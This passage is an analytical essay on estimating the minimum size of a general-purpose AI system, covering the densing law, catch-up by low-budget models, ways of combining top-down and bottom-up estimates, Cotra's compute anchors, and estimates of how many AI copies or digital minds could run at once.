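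The MMLU series gives a similar rate if it starts from PaLM, but if it starts from Chinchilla, model size halves only about every six months. Xiao and colleagues also found that density, measured on MMLU alone, grew 50% faster after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 than before it. They attribute this to more investment and the spread of good open models, which gave more researchers something to improve.

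The trend also can't last long. After five more years of it, a model could match Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, with only about 19 million. That is fewer than the 30 million that already look too few to hold an educated adult's knowledge. Xiao and colleagues expect the law to hold for "a considerable period" because investment will continue, but that leaves open how much a parameter can store.

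The law does not seem to hold for obscure facts, which newer models in Li's tests recall no better than older ones of the same size. If density had doubled every 3.5 months for such facts, scores at a fixed size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month across his 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026. They rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Scores rose by 0.03 points a month on SimpleQA, another test of plain facts, though from only ten models, and by 0.58 points a month on MMLU.

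This narrows the law's scope, but Li goes too far in calling it a falsification, since none of the five original tests was about obscure facts. A top-down estimator can't apply a 3.5-month halving to the part of a model that stores facts, and that part may limit how small the model can get once the rest has shrunk.

The scores may also overstate the ability of small models. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some developers tune their models too closely to well-known tests, and that some training data contain material similar to the test questions. To reduce the problem, they excluded models with additional instruction training, but many developers now mix instruction data into the main training run.

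### Smaller files and cheaper training

A smaller model may have cost more to train. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the rise in density to larger and cleaner sets of training data. The first Llama models learned from up to 1.4 trillion tokens, and Llama 3 from 15 trillion. With about six operations per parameter per token, the training costs of the largest Llama 1 and the smallest Llama 3 were:

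- Llama 1, 65 billion parameters: 6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 operations
- Llama 3, 8 billion parameters: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 operations

The two models have similar MMLU scores. The newer one takes up an eighth of the space but needed about 30% more computation to train. Developers accept the extra computation because they train a model once and then run it billions of times.

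The training computation needed to reach a given accuracy has fallen more slowly than model size. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could affect the economy, cites studies in which this computation halved every 9 to 16 months. That is a 1.7- to 2.5-fold reduction each year, compared with an elevenfold reduction in size under the densing law.

Price is a poor substitute for either measure. Xiao and colleagues note that the price of a million tokens from a model at least as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 in December 2022 to $0.075 in August 2024, a factor of 267. That drop came partly from smaller models and partly from software that makes better use of the chips.

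The largest reductions in size also seem to have come more from training new models than from shrinking old ones. Xiao and colleagues compared several pruned or distilled models with the larger ones they came from, and only Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters had a higher density than its parent. The researchers suspect that developers did not train the others for long enough after shrinking them.

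### Whether low-budget models catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that models trained on a small fixed budget will eventually come close to the best ones. They measure quality by loss, a number that falls as a model gets better at predicting text, and use a published formula for how loss depends on training computation, C:

loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

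The term 1.7 is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. As C grows, the rest shrinks towards zero, so each further multiplication of C reduces the loss by less.

They then compare two developers who both start with $1,000. Chips give each of them 1.4 times as much computation per dollar every year, and better algorithms make that computation 2.8 times as effective. One developer keeps spending $1,000 per model, while the other multiplies spending by about 3.6 a year. With these figures the difference in loss develops as follows:

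| Years after the start | Difference in loss |
|---|---|
| 3.3 (the peak) | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.01 |

By the twentieth year, the richer developer would have to spend about $110 trillion on a model, roughly the annual output of the world economy. Spending would have to level off long before that, which would help the poorer developer catch up. With an older formula in which loss falls more slowly, the gap peaks after about ten years instead of three.

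The argument assumes that both developers train on the same kind of data and have access to the same algorithms. They won't have the same algorithms if the leaders keep their methods secret. The argument also assumes that the formula holds far beyond the range in which researchers have tested it. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether the result applies to models that learn from their own output or by trial and error, because such models no longer just approximate a fixed body of human text. Much of the recent progress in reasoning comes from that kind of training.

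For the gap between the models to close, a small difference in loss must also mean a small difference in usefulness, which depends on the task. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the first paper that shares all three of its authors, works out when this happens. Any score with a ceiling, such as a percentage on an exam, converges because both models end up close to the same maximum. A score without a ceiling converges only if it grows more slowly than log(log C). In the paper's example, a software engineer who wants a higher success rate on tasks of a few hours will eventually see little difference between the models. Another engineer, who wants a model to finish the longest possible tasks with acceptable reliability, will continue to prefer the expensive one.

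Reliability improves slowly. In a simplified version of the same theory, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training computation. Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9%, which would let a system finish most hundred-step projects, would take nearly 3 million times as much. A developer with a fixed budget would need about eleven years of shared progress to reach 99.9%.

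Convergence matters less for the minimum size of a general-purpose system than for competition between companies, because a small model only has to reach a fixed level of ability, however much the best models improve. Contests between machines may have no such level, though MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a summary of the original argument, mentions that returns may diminish even there as play approaches perfection.

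A low-budget model is not necessarily small. Part of the improvement in the calculation comes from cheaper chips, which let the poorer developer train a larger network for the same $1,000. The evidence on size is also weaker than the evidence on price. Gundlach and colleagues found that models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens were quickly catching up with the best models on a harder version of MMLU. When they sorted models by parameter count, the data were inconclusive, and the gap seemed constant or even widening.

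### How much efficiency is left to gain

If researchers knew the maximum possible efficiency, they could work out how much further solutions could shrink. *GATE* uses an estimate of this limit in its simulations and calls it "highly speculative". The estimate covers computation, not storage, and gives the number of 2025 operations that one operation could eventually replace. The permitted values range from 50 to 100,000,000. The default is unclear, because a table gives 10,000 and the text gives 100,000.

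One rough argument for the range is that algorithms have improved about 10,000-fold since 2014, so another 10,000-fold improvement seems reasonable. Another is that a person's brain performs perhaps 10^24 operations in its first 30 years, while an earlier forecast estimated that training a general system would take 10^36. That difference would leave room for a trillionfold reduction, but only if the forecast was right about how inefficient current methods are.

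The remaining argument concerns ImageNet and includes an estimate of size. A theorem by Bubeck and Sellke says that a network which fits *n* examples smoothly, each with *d* independent features, needs at least about *n* × *d* parameters. *GATE* takes *n* as the 1,000 categories and *d* as 40, which gives 40,000 parameters. It then allows 400,000 pieces of training data:

6 × 40,000 × 400,000 ≈ 10^11 operations

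A leading network of 2021 took 4 × 10^21, so the possible saving would be ten orders of magnitude. But *n* in the theorem is the number of training examples, and ImageNet has about 1.3 million of them. Using that number for both the parameters and the data gives about 50 million parameters and 1.6 × 10^17 operations, and the saving falls to between four and five orders of magnitude. Changing the reading of one symbol thus moves the ceiling by a factor of more than 100,000. (Fifty million parameters can't be a strict minimum for the task either, since SqueezeNet reached a lower accuracy with little more than a million.)

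Converting such a ceiling into bytes requires an assumption about how model size scales with training computation. If the best model size grows with the square root of training computation, as it did in the Chinchilla experiments, a 50-fold to 100-million-fold reduction in computation corresponds to a model 7 to 10,000 times smaller. That range is too wide to use for correcting a top-down estimate.

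### How wrong each method would have been

The table gives the factor between each starting size and the size of the smallest later solution. EfficientQA, the question-answering contest, is a fourth case.

| Task | Top-down: divide the first system by | Bottom-up: multiply the small system by |
|---|---|---|
| More than 60% on MMLU | 47 | 0.5 |
| AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet | 510 | 2 |
| 25% on EfficientQA | 195 (from the smallest reference system) | no clear starting point |
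| Champion-level chess | no useful size in bytes | at most 98, if the small programs are that strong |

Using the size of the first successful system as an estimate of the size required would have given a figure roughly 50 to 500 times too high. These are lower limits on the error, because nobody has shown that the later systems are as small as possible. The bottom-up corrections look much smaller, but the starting points were chosen partly with hindsight. Flan-T5-XL, for example, was already close to passing the exam. Someone starting from Horne's chess program in 1983 would have had no good reason to choose a factor of 98 over 10 or 10,000.

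The small systems in the table also did the same kind of work as the large ones. LeNet-5 classified images, and *1K ZX Chess* played chess. A puzzle network such as the Tiny Recursive Model has no language, so any correction for its missing abilities has to cover kinds of work it has never done. None of these cases shows how large that correction should be.

The top-down corrections may not transfer either. Chinchilla could do much more than pass MMLU, and the 47-fold reduction doesn't account for abilities the exam didn't test. A score of 60% is also low for an exam on which specialists get about 90% in their own fields. The higher the required score and the broader the task, the less a smaller model can leave out.

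Some of the early savings were available only once. Many large models of 2020 to 2022 were trained on too little text for their size, so developers could match them with smaller models trained for longer. Most of today's models have already been trained on much more text for their size. A developer who starts from Qwen 3.8 with 27 billion parameters can therefore expect a smaller reduction than one who started from PaLM.

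Finally, researchers can make this comparison only for tasks that some machine has solved, and they tend to publish it when the reduction is impressive. Some corrections are too small because people stop shrinking a system once it fits the device they have in mind. But tasks that need a large system whatever the method would more often be missing from the table, because they would still be unsolved or have no small version to report. Running a company for a year may be such a task, and we can't tell from the table whether it is.

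## Combining the two estimates into a range

Someone who makes both estimates usually ends up with two numbers that are far apart, one probably too low and the other probably too high. Turning them into a range takes four steps:

1. Choose one target, such as a day's work in most fields, and one measure, such as total parameters, and use them for both estimates.
2. Put both starting sizes on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal factors.
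3. Multiply the low figure by the correction for missing abilities, and divide the high figure by the correction for removable size.
4. State the range between the results and how likely the minimum sufficient size is to lie inside it.

The last step is to state how likely the range is to contain the true size. Without that probability, a range of 20 to 500 billion parameters means little, because one author might be almost certain of it and another might give it a 50% chance.

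The scale should be logarithmic because the errors are multiplicative. The ordinary average of 4 billion and 5 trillion is about 2.5 trillion, and it would barely change if the low figure were 400 million. The halfway point on a logarithmic scale is the geometric mean, the square root of the product, which here is about 140 billion. A tenfold change in either figure changes the geometric mean by a factor of about 3.2.

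### A model of the two errors

Let *m* be the logarithm to base 10 of the minimum sufficient size, so that *m* is 11 if 100 billion parameters are enough. The logarithms of the two uncorrected figures are then:

bottom-up figure: b = m − s + e₁

top-down figure: t = m + x + e₂

Here *s* is the shortfall of the bottom-up figure and *x* is the excess of the top-down one, both in orders of magnitude. The terms e₁ and e₂ are random errors that average out to zero. The halfway point between the figures is:

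(b + t) ÷ 2 = m + (x − s) ÷ 2 + (e₁ + e₂) ÷ 2

The geometric mean of the uncorrected figures is therefore right on average only if the shortfall equals the excess, and there is no general reason why they should be equal. If the small system is 10 times too small and the large one is 1,000 times too large, then *s* is 1, *x* is 3, and the geometric mean is 10 times too high.

The distance between the figures is:

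t − b = s + x + (e₂ − e₁)

The gap between the two estimates gives a rough value for the low estimate's shortfall plus the high estimate's excess, but the centre of the range depends on the difference between these two errors. A gap of three orders of magnitude is equally compatible with a minimum size near the low estimate, near the high one or anywhere between. To choose among these, an estimator needs separate evidence about how much to correct each estimate.

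Once both figures have been corrected, the geometric mean is a sensible centre if they are about equally reliable. If they aren't, the more reliable figure should count for more. The usual measure of reliability is the standard deviation, the typical size of an error. For the common bell-shaped distribution, 90% of errors are smaller than 1.645 standard deviations. With independent errors, the best weights are:

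weight of the bottom-up figure = σ₂² ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂²)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the bottom-up and top-down figures. A figure with twice the standard deviation of the other gets a weight of only 20%.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the smallest model with a fair command of language and general knowledge has 4 billion parameters, and that the best current model has 5 trillion. The geometric mean of the two sizes is about 140 billion parameters, and they are 3.1 orders of magnitude apart.

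The estimator thinks the small model would have to grow fivefold to gain the abilities it lacks, and that the large one could shrink tenfold without losing generality:

4 billion × 5 = 20 billion

5 trillion ÷ 10 = 500 billion

The new centre is √(20 billion × 500 billion) = 100 billion parameters, and the width has fallen to 1.4 orders of magnitude. At 8 bits per parameter, the range is 20 to 500 gigabytes. If the estimator is 90% confident that the true size is in this range, the standard deviation is 1.4 ÷ (2 × 1.645), or about 0.42 orders of magnitude.

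Weighting the two figures unequally moves the centre of the range. If the bottom-up figure has a standard deviation of 0.8 and the top-down figure has one of 0.4, the centre rises from 100 billion to about 260 billion.

The table shows how the range changes with the corrections:

| Correction for missing abilities | Correction for removable size | Range | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 4 billion to 5 trillion | 140 billion |
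| 5 | 10 | 20 to 500 billion | 100 billion |
| 2 | 10 | 8 to 500 billion | 63 billion |
| 20 | 10 | 80 to 500 billion | 200 billion |
| 5 | 3 | 20 billion to 1.7 trillion | 180 billion |
| 5 | 50 | 20 to 100 billion | 45 billion |
| 5 | 100 | 20 to 50 billion | 32 billion |

If one correction changes by some factor, the centre changes by the square root of that factor, so a fourfold change only doubles or halves the centre. Raising both corrections by the same factor narrows the range without moving the centre. This can make an estimator look better informed even though he has only made bolder assumptions.

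In this example, the correction for removable size probably matters more, because its plausible values are further apart. On narrower tasks, the first successful systems were 50 to 500 times larger than necessary, while quantization alone can roughly halve a model already stored at 8 bits per parameter. Dividing 5 trillion by 2 gives 2.5 trillion, and dividing it by 500 gives 10 billion. The correction for missing abilities may be just as uncertain, but there is less evidence for setting its limits.

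The starting points matter less than they seem to, as long as the corrections change with them. If an estimator starts from Qwen 3.8, which has 27 billion parameters, instead of a 4-billion-parameter model, the correction for missing abilities should be smaller because Qwen 3.8 lacks fewer of them. Keeping the correction at a factor of five would put the low end at 135 billion parameters.

### What the width means

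If both corrections were exactly right and there were no random errors, the two corrected figures would be equal. Instead, the corrections leave a disagreement of 1.4 orders of magnitude. The estimator's 90% confidence must therefore have another basis, and the same model can be used to check it.

Averaging two independent figures with equal standard deviations divides the standard deviation by √2. The 0.42 in the example therefore corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.6 for each figure. That is a reasonable value for the top-down one. Li's 90% range for the size of a closed model extends a factor of 3.2 in each direction, which is a standard deviation of about 0.31. If the estimator is also 90% sure that the true correction for removable size is within a factor of about seven of his own, that adds a standard deviation of 0.5. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of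 their squares:

√(0.31² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.59

With errors of this size, two unbiased estimates would differ by 1.4 or more orders of magnitude only about one time in ten. The gap could be due to chance, to corrections that are too small, or to errors that are larger than the estimator thinks. If the errors are larger, the range should be wider.

### When the ends cross

Larger corrections can push the bottom-up figure, usually the low end of the range, above the top-down figure. With factors of 30 and 500, the example gives a bottom-up figure of 120 billion and a top-down figure of 10 billion. Both are estimates of the same quantity, so either can come out higher without contradiction. If the corrections are right on average and the errors are symmetrical, the bottom-up figure should be higher about half the time. An estimator who never gets a higher bottom-up figure is probably correcting too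 little.

The first step is to look for a mismatch. One figure may count active parameters and the other total parameters, or the two may have different targets. The estimator may also have made the same correction twice, for example by dividing the size of an already distilled model by the full factor for distillation.

If there is no such mistake, the geometric mean is still the centre, but the width should come from the errors of the two figures and no longer from the distance between them. If the distance set the width, two figures that happened to coincide would imply that the size was known exactly. In the crossed example, the centre is about 35 billion, and a standard deviation of 0.42 in log10 units gives a 90% range of about 7 to 170 billion.

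The size of the crossing matters too. If each figure has a standard deviation of 0.6 orders of magnitude, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.85, so the crossing of 1.1 orders here is unremarkable. A crossing of three orders would mean that at least one of the corrections, or an assumption behind it, is wrong, and the estimator should find the fault before combining the estimates.

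A working example overrides these estimates. If a model with 1 trillion parameters demonstrably does the work but the corrected bottom-up estimate is 3 trillion, the correction for missing abilities was too large.

### Errors that both estimates share

If both estimates share an error, *c*, in addition to any separate errors, subtracting one estimate from the other cancels *c*, but averaging them leaves it in full. Two estimates can therefore agree closely even when both are wrong by a factor of ten.

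This happens most easily when both starting models were chosen for their scores on the same test. If the test doesn't cover long-term memory, the small model can look closer to general-purpose than it is, and the large one can look as if it has everything it needs. Both corrected figures will then be too low. A shared architecture can cause the opposite error, since nearly all current language models are variations on the transformer. If another design could do the same work with a tenth of the parameters, both figures could be ten times too high.

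The agreement can even be guaranteed in advance. Qwen 3.8 has about the same score on one index as a DeepSeek model 63 times its size. An estimator might use that comparison to set the correction for removable size at 63, then use Qwen 3.8 as the small starting model as well:

1.7 trillion ÷ 63 ≈ 27 billion

The top-down estimate has simply reproduced the size of the small model. The estimator has one piece of evidence and has used it twice.

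Statisticians can allow for shared errors if they know how large they are. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, describe a method that treats each expert's estimate as an observation with an error, and combines the observations using the known correlations between those errors. Nobody has measured such correlations for estimates of AI size, so an estimator has to guess. In the worked example, a shared error with a standard deviation of 0.5 would raise the total from 0.42 to about 0.66:

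√(0.42² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.66

The 90% range would then be about 8 billion to 1.2 trillion instead of 20 to 500 billion. Adding more models of the same kind would not narrow the range much, because they would all share the error. Measurements of how much people remember, or other evidence of a different kind, could narrow it more.

### Averaging and multiplying distributions

An estimator can also express each method's estimate as a probability distribution, a curve showing how likely each size is, and then combine the curves. Koliander and colleagues emphasise that no rule for combining them is best in every situation, and that different rules can give very different results.

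Linear pooling averages the curves, so a size is plausible if either method makes it plausible. The rule suits someone who thinks one method is right and the other misguided, but doesn't know which. Koliander and colleagues show that linear pooling is equivalent to assigning a probability to each model and averaging over the models.

Multiplicative pooling multiplies the curves, so a size must be plausible by both methods. This is the correct rule when the two methods draw on separate evidence and their errors are independent. It also requires dividing out whatever belief the methods started from:

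combined curve ∝ bottom-up curve × top-down curve ÷ starting curve

If both estimates start from the same belief, multiplying them without dividing by that belief counts it twice. For example, if both estimators assumed that the answer was probably near the brain's size, that assumption would look like a finding.

Logarithmic pooling is a compromise that takes the geometric mean of the two curves. If both methods produce the same curve, pooling returns that curve, whereas multiplying would make it narrower. Pooling is therefore a reasonable choice when the two estimates share much of their evidence.

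The rules give these results for the worked example, with a standard deviation of 0.6 for each method and no strong starting belief:

| Rule | 90% range |
|---|---|
| Multiplicative pooling | 20 to 500 billion |
| Logarithmic pooling | 10 to 970 billion |
| Linear pooling | 3.4 billion to 2.9 trillion |

The centre is 100 billion in every case, but on a logarithmic scale, averaging gives a range twice as wide as multiplying does, and almost as wide as the gap between the uncorrected figures.

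*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that logarithmic pooling usually does better than linear pooling on real-world data. One likely reason is that it gives more weight to low probabilities. Suppose the bottom-up method gives a 0.1% chance that a system needs more than a trillion parameters, and the top-down method gives 50%. Linear pooling combines these into about 25%, while logarithmic pooling gives about 3%, as *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) calculates for a forecast with the same numbers.

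Whether 3% is better than 25% depends on where the 0.1% came from. If it rests on strong evidence, it should pull the combined estimate down to 3%, but a 0.1% from an overconfident estimator would pull it down just as far. Forecasters of elections or the weather eventually find out how reliable their low probabilities were. Nobody has yet been able to check estimates of the minimum size of a general-purpose system this way, so extreme probabilities deserve more suspicion here.

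I would use multiplicative pooling only if the two methods' corrections rest on separate evidence. Both methods usually rely on current language models and similar tests, so a result between those of logarithmic and linear pooling is easier to defend.

### Soft ends and hard limits

The true minimum could fall outside such a range. No one has shown that a general-purpose system with fewer than 20 billion parameters is impossible. The 500 billion in the example is not a proven upper bound either, because it comes from dividing a model's size by ten without building the smaller model. If Kimi K3 is general-purpose, the minimum is at most its 2.8 trillion parameters, and an estimator who accepts this should cut off the curve there.

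The difference matters if someone uses the range to make a rule. If a regulator exempted every device with less than 20 gigabytes of memory, there would be a 5% chance, by the estimator's figures, that a general-purpose system could fit on an exempt device. The chance would be higher if developers stored each parameter in 4 bits.

Setting the probability outside a range to exactly zero also causes trouble when the estimator combines that range with another estimate, because zero multiplied by any number is zero. Neither multiplicative nor logarithmic pooling can restore a size that one method has ruled out. Koliander and colleagues therefore restrict both rules to curves that are above zero everywhere.

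A bell curve never gives a probability of exactly zero, but it can give one that is unreasonably small. With a centre of 100 billion parameters and a standard deviation of 0.42 orders of magnitude, the chance that a billion parameters would be enough is roughly one in a million. The evidence doesn't justify that much confidence, because researchers have often found much smaller solutions than expected.

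One remedy is to allow some probability that the whole calculation is misguided. Suppose the estimator gives the original curve 80% of the weight and a much wider curve, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the other 20%. The chance that a billion parameters are enough rises to about 2%, and the 90% range becomes 8 billion to 1.3 trillion. The 20% is a guess, but using only the original curve would assign zero probability to the calculation being misguided.

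### Cotra's weighted anchors

The best-known attempt to combine very different estimates of what general AI requires is a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. She forecast how much computation training an AI system that could transform the economy would take. Training computation is different from stored size, but she faced the same difficulty in combining the estimates.

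Cotra used six reference points, which she called anchors. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10^24 operations, and the highest was the computation performed by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10^41. The others combined the size of the brain or the genome with assumptions about how much training a network would need. She turned each anchor into a probability distribution and averaged them with these weights:

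| Anchor | Weight |
|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 5% |
| Neural network, short training tasks | 20% |
| Neural network, medium training tasks | 30% |
| Neural network, long training tasks | 15% |
| Genome | 10% |
| Evolution | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that none of the anchors was enough. This is linear pooling, and it was the right rule because the anchors are rival accounts of what training would take, so if one is correct, the others mostly aren't. Multiplying the curves, which are as much as 17 orders of magnitude apart, would have given a narrow peak at a size that is unlikely under most of the anchors.

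Her median was about 10^35 operations. The halfway point between the lowest and highest anchors is 10^32.5, about 300 times lower. Her median therefore depended heavily on the weights she gave the middle anchors, which were her own judgement.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that none of the anchors had much to do with the computation an engineered system would need. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that general AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. If he is right, the anchors share an error that no choice of weights can remove. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that the report was better for setting rough bounds than for finding a precise answer. That defence is reasonable, but it leaves the median with much less meaning.

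For stored size, Yudkowsky's objection applies more to a count of synapses than to estimates based on trained models. A model that does most of the required work is clearly related to a system that does all of it, though only loosely, since the eventual system's design could be quite different.

### How many systems could run at once

An error in the size of one system carries over into estimates of how many could run at the same time. One calculation posted online uses a simple formula:

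number of systems = available computation ÷ computation per system

It assumes that a developer trains a general-purpose system for 100 days and then uses the same chips to run copies of it. For 2030, it projects a training run of 1.9 × 10^29 operations, which implies chips that can perform 2.2 × 10^22 operations per second. If each copy needs 10^15 operations per second, Carlsmith's figure for a brain, those chips could run 22 million copies.

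A tenfold change in the computation per system changes the result tenfold:

| Operations per second per system | Systems in 2030 | Compared with 135 million full-time US workers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 220 million | 163% |
| 10^15 | 22 million | 16% |
| 10^16 | 2.2 million | 1.6% |

In the discussion of the calculation, one commenter preferred 10^14, while another, who had spent several months on the question, arrived at about 10^15. This tenfold difference, which looks minor in a report about the brain, changes the estimated workforce from larger than that of the United States to about a sixth the size of the US workforce.

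Reliability has a similar effect. If a system has to write ten times as many tokens as a person would need for the same work, a given set of chips replaces a tenth as many people. (The calculation includes a factor for this, but its printed formula divides by the factor when it should multiply. Its table of results has the correction the right way round.)

The calculation also tries three other methods, which measure a person's output in tokens. With the most demanding of its benchmarks, 13.33 tokens per second, they compare with the brain method as follows for 2030:

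| Method | Systems |
|---|---|
| Running costs grow in proportion to training costs, as for GPT-3 | 7,800 |
| Speed of future chips on a model 100 times the size of GPT-4 | 20 million |
| Brain's computation | 22 million |
| Running costs stay at GPT-4's level | 6.1 billion |

The chip and brain methods agree well, but the lowest and highest of the four results are almost six orders of magnitude apart. Their ordinary average is 1.5 billion, essentially a quarter of the largest, while their geometric mean is 12 million. The authors' average of all their estimates, for all the years they considered, was 2.8 billion, but it fell to 61 million when they left out the ten highest and ten lowest. They were right to report both, because a single average would have hidden that a few very high estimates determined it.

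Some commenters questioned the other half of the formula. They argued that a company with such systems could earn enough to rent most of the world's chips, so the number of copies would soon depend on the global supply. The authors replied that long contracts would tie up many of those chips for a while. The number of copies would remain uncertain even if a system's size were known exactly.

If every parameter were active, the number of copies would vary by a factor of 25 across the worked range of 20 to 500 billion parameters. It could vary more if some designs used only a small share of their parameters for each token. Developers therefore need the active count to work out how many copies they can run, even if their estimate of the total is correct.

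### Brains and models as units for digital minds

Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) makes a similar calculation, using both brains and current models as units. Shiller defines digital minds as AI systems with traits, such as stable goals, a personality and flexible intelligence, that might make them candidates for moral consideration. This differs from general-purpose ability, but his choice of units shows the same problem.

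In his moderate scenario, the world's AI chips can perform 6.16 × 10^23 operations per second in 2030. If 0.01% of that capacity runs digital minds, the number depends on the unit:

| Unit | Operations per second | Digital minds in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole human brain | 10^15 | 62,000 |
| Part of the brain used for thinking | 10^14 | 620,000 |
| Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters | 1.4 × 10^12 | 44 million |

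The first and last results differ by a factor of about 700, although both are for the same scenario and the same share of the chips. The Llama figures assume that the model processes 100 tokens per second.

Shiller bases his main results on the small Llama model, a bottom-up estimate with no correction for missing abilities. He argues that models of this size are far from optimal, and that their shortcomings may be due more to training and design than to a lack of complexity. His estimate could be right, but a fivefold correction would cut the 44 million to about 9 million. Using the geometric mean of the brain and the small model, 3.7 × 10^13 operations per second, would give about 1.6 million.

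Shiller also estimates how many digital minds people will want, by predicting demand for virtual friends, assistants, robot workers and other uses. His median for 2030 is 4.8 million, compared with 44 million from the chip estimate. For 2035, the figures are 253 million from demand and 532 million from chips. The closer agreement in 2035 is weaker support than it seems, because demand and capacity are different quantities. Shiller also considers shares of capacity from 0.001% to 10% possible, so a different choice of share could have made the capacity estimate a tenth as large or a thousand times as large. The comparison is better support for his main use of the capacity figure, which is to check whether a shortage of chips would hold back demand.

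The mean of his demand estimate for 2030 is 265 million, 55 times the median, because some uses have a small chance of becoming enormous. His high figure of 2.3 billion is the sum of the 97.5th percentiles for every use. That sum would be the 97.5th percentile of the total only if all the uses reached their high values together, so it is an extreme case unless the uses are very closely linked.

One of the units contains an arithmetic error. Shiller gives 8 × 10^14 operations per second for Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters, but by his own rule of two operations per parameter per token, 100 tokens take 8 × 10^13 operations. The corrected figure raises the number of minds from 77,000 to about 760,000. It also moves the model from near his figure for the whole brain to near his figure for the thinking part of the brain.
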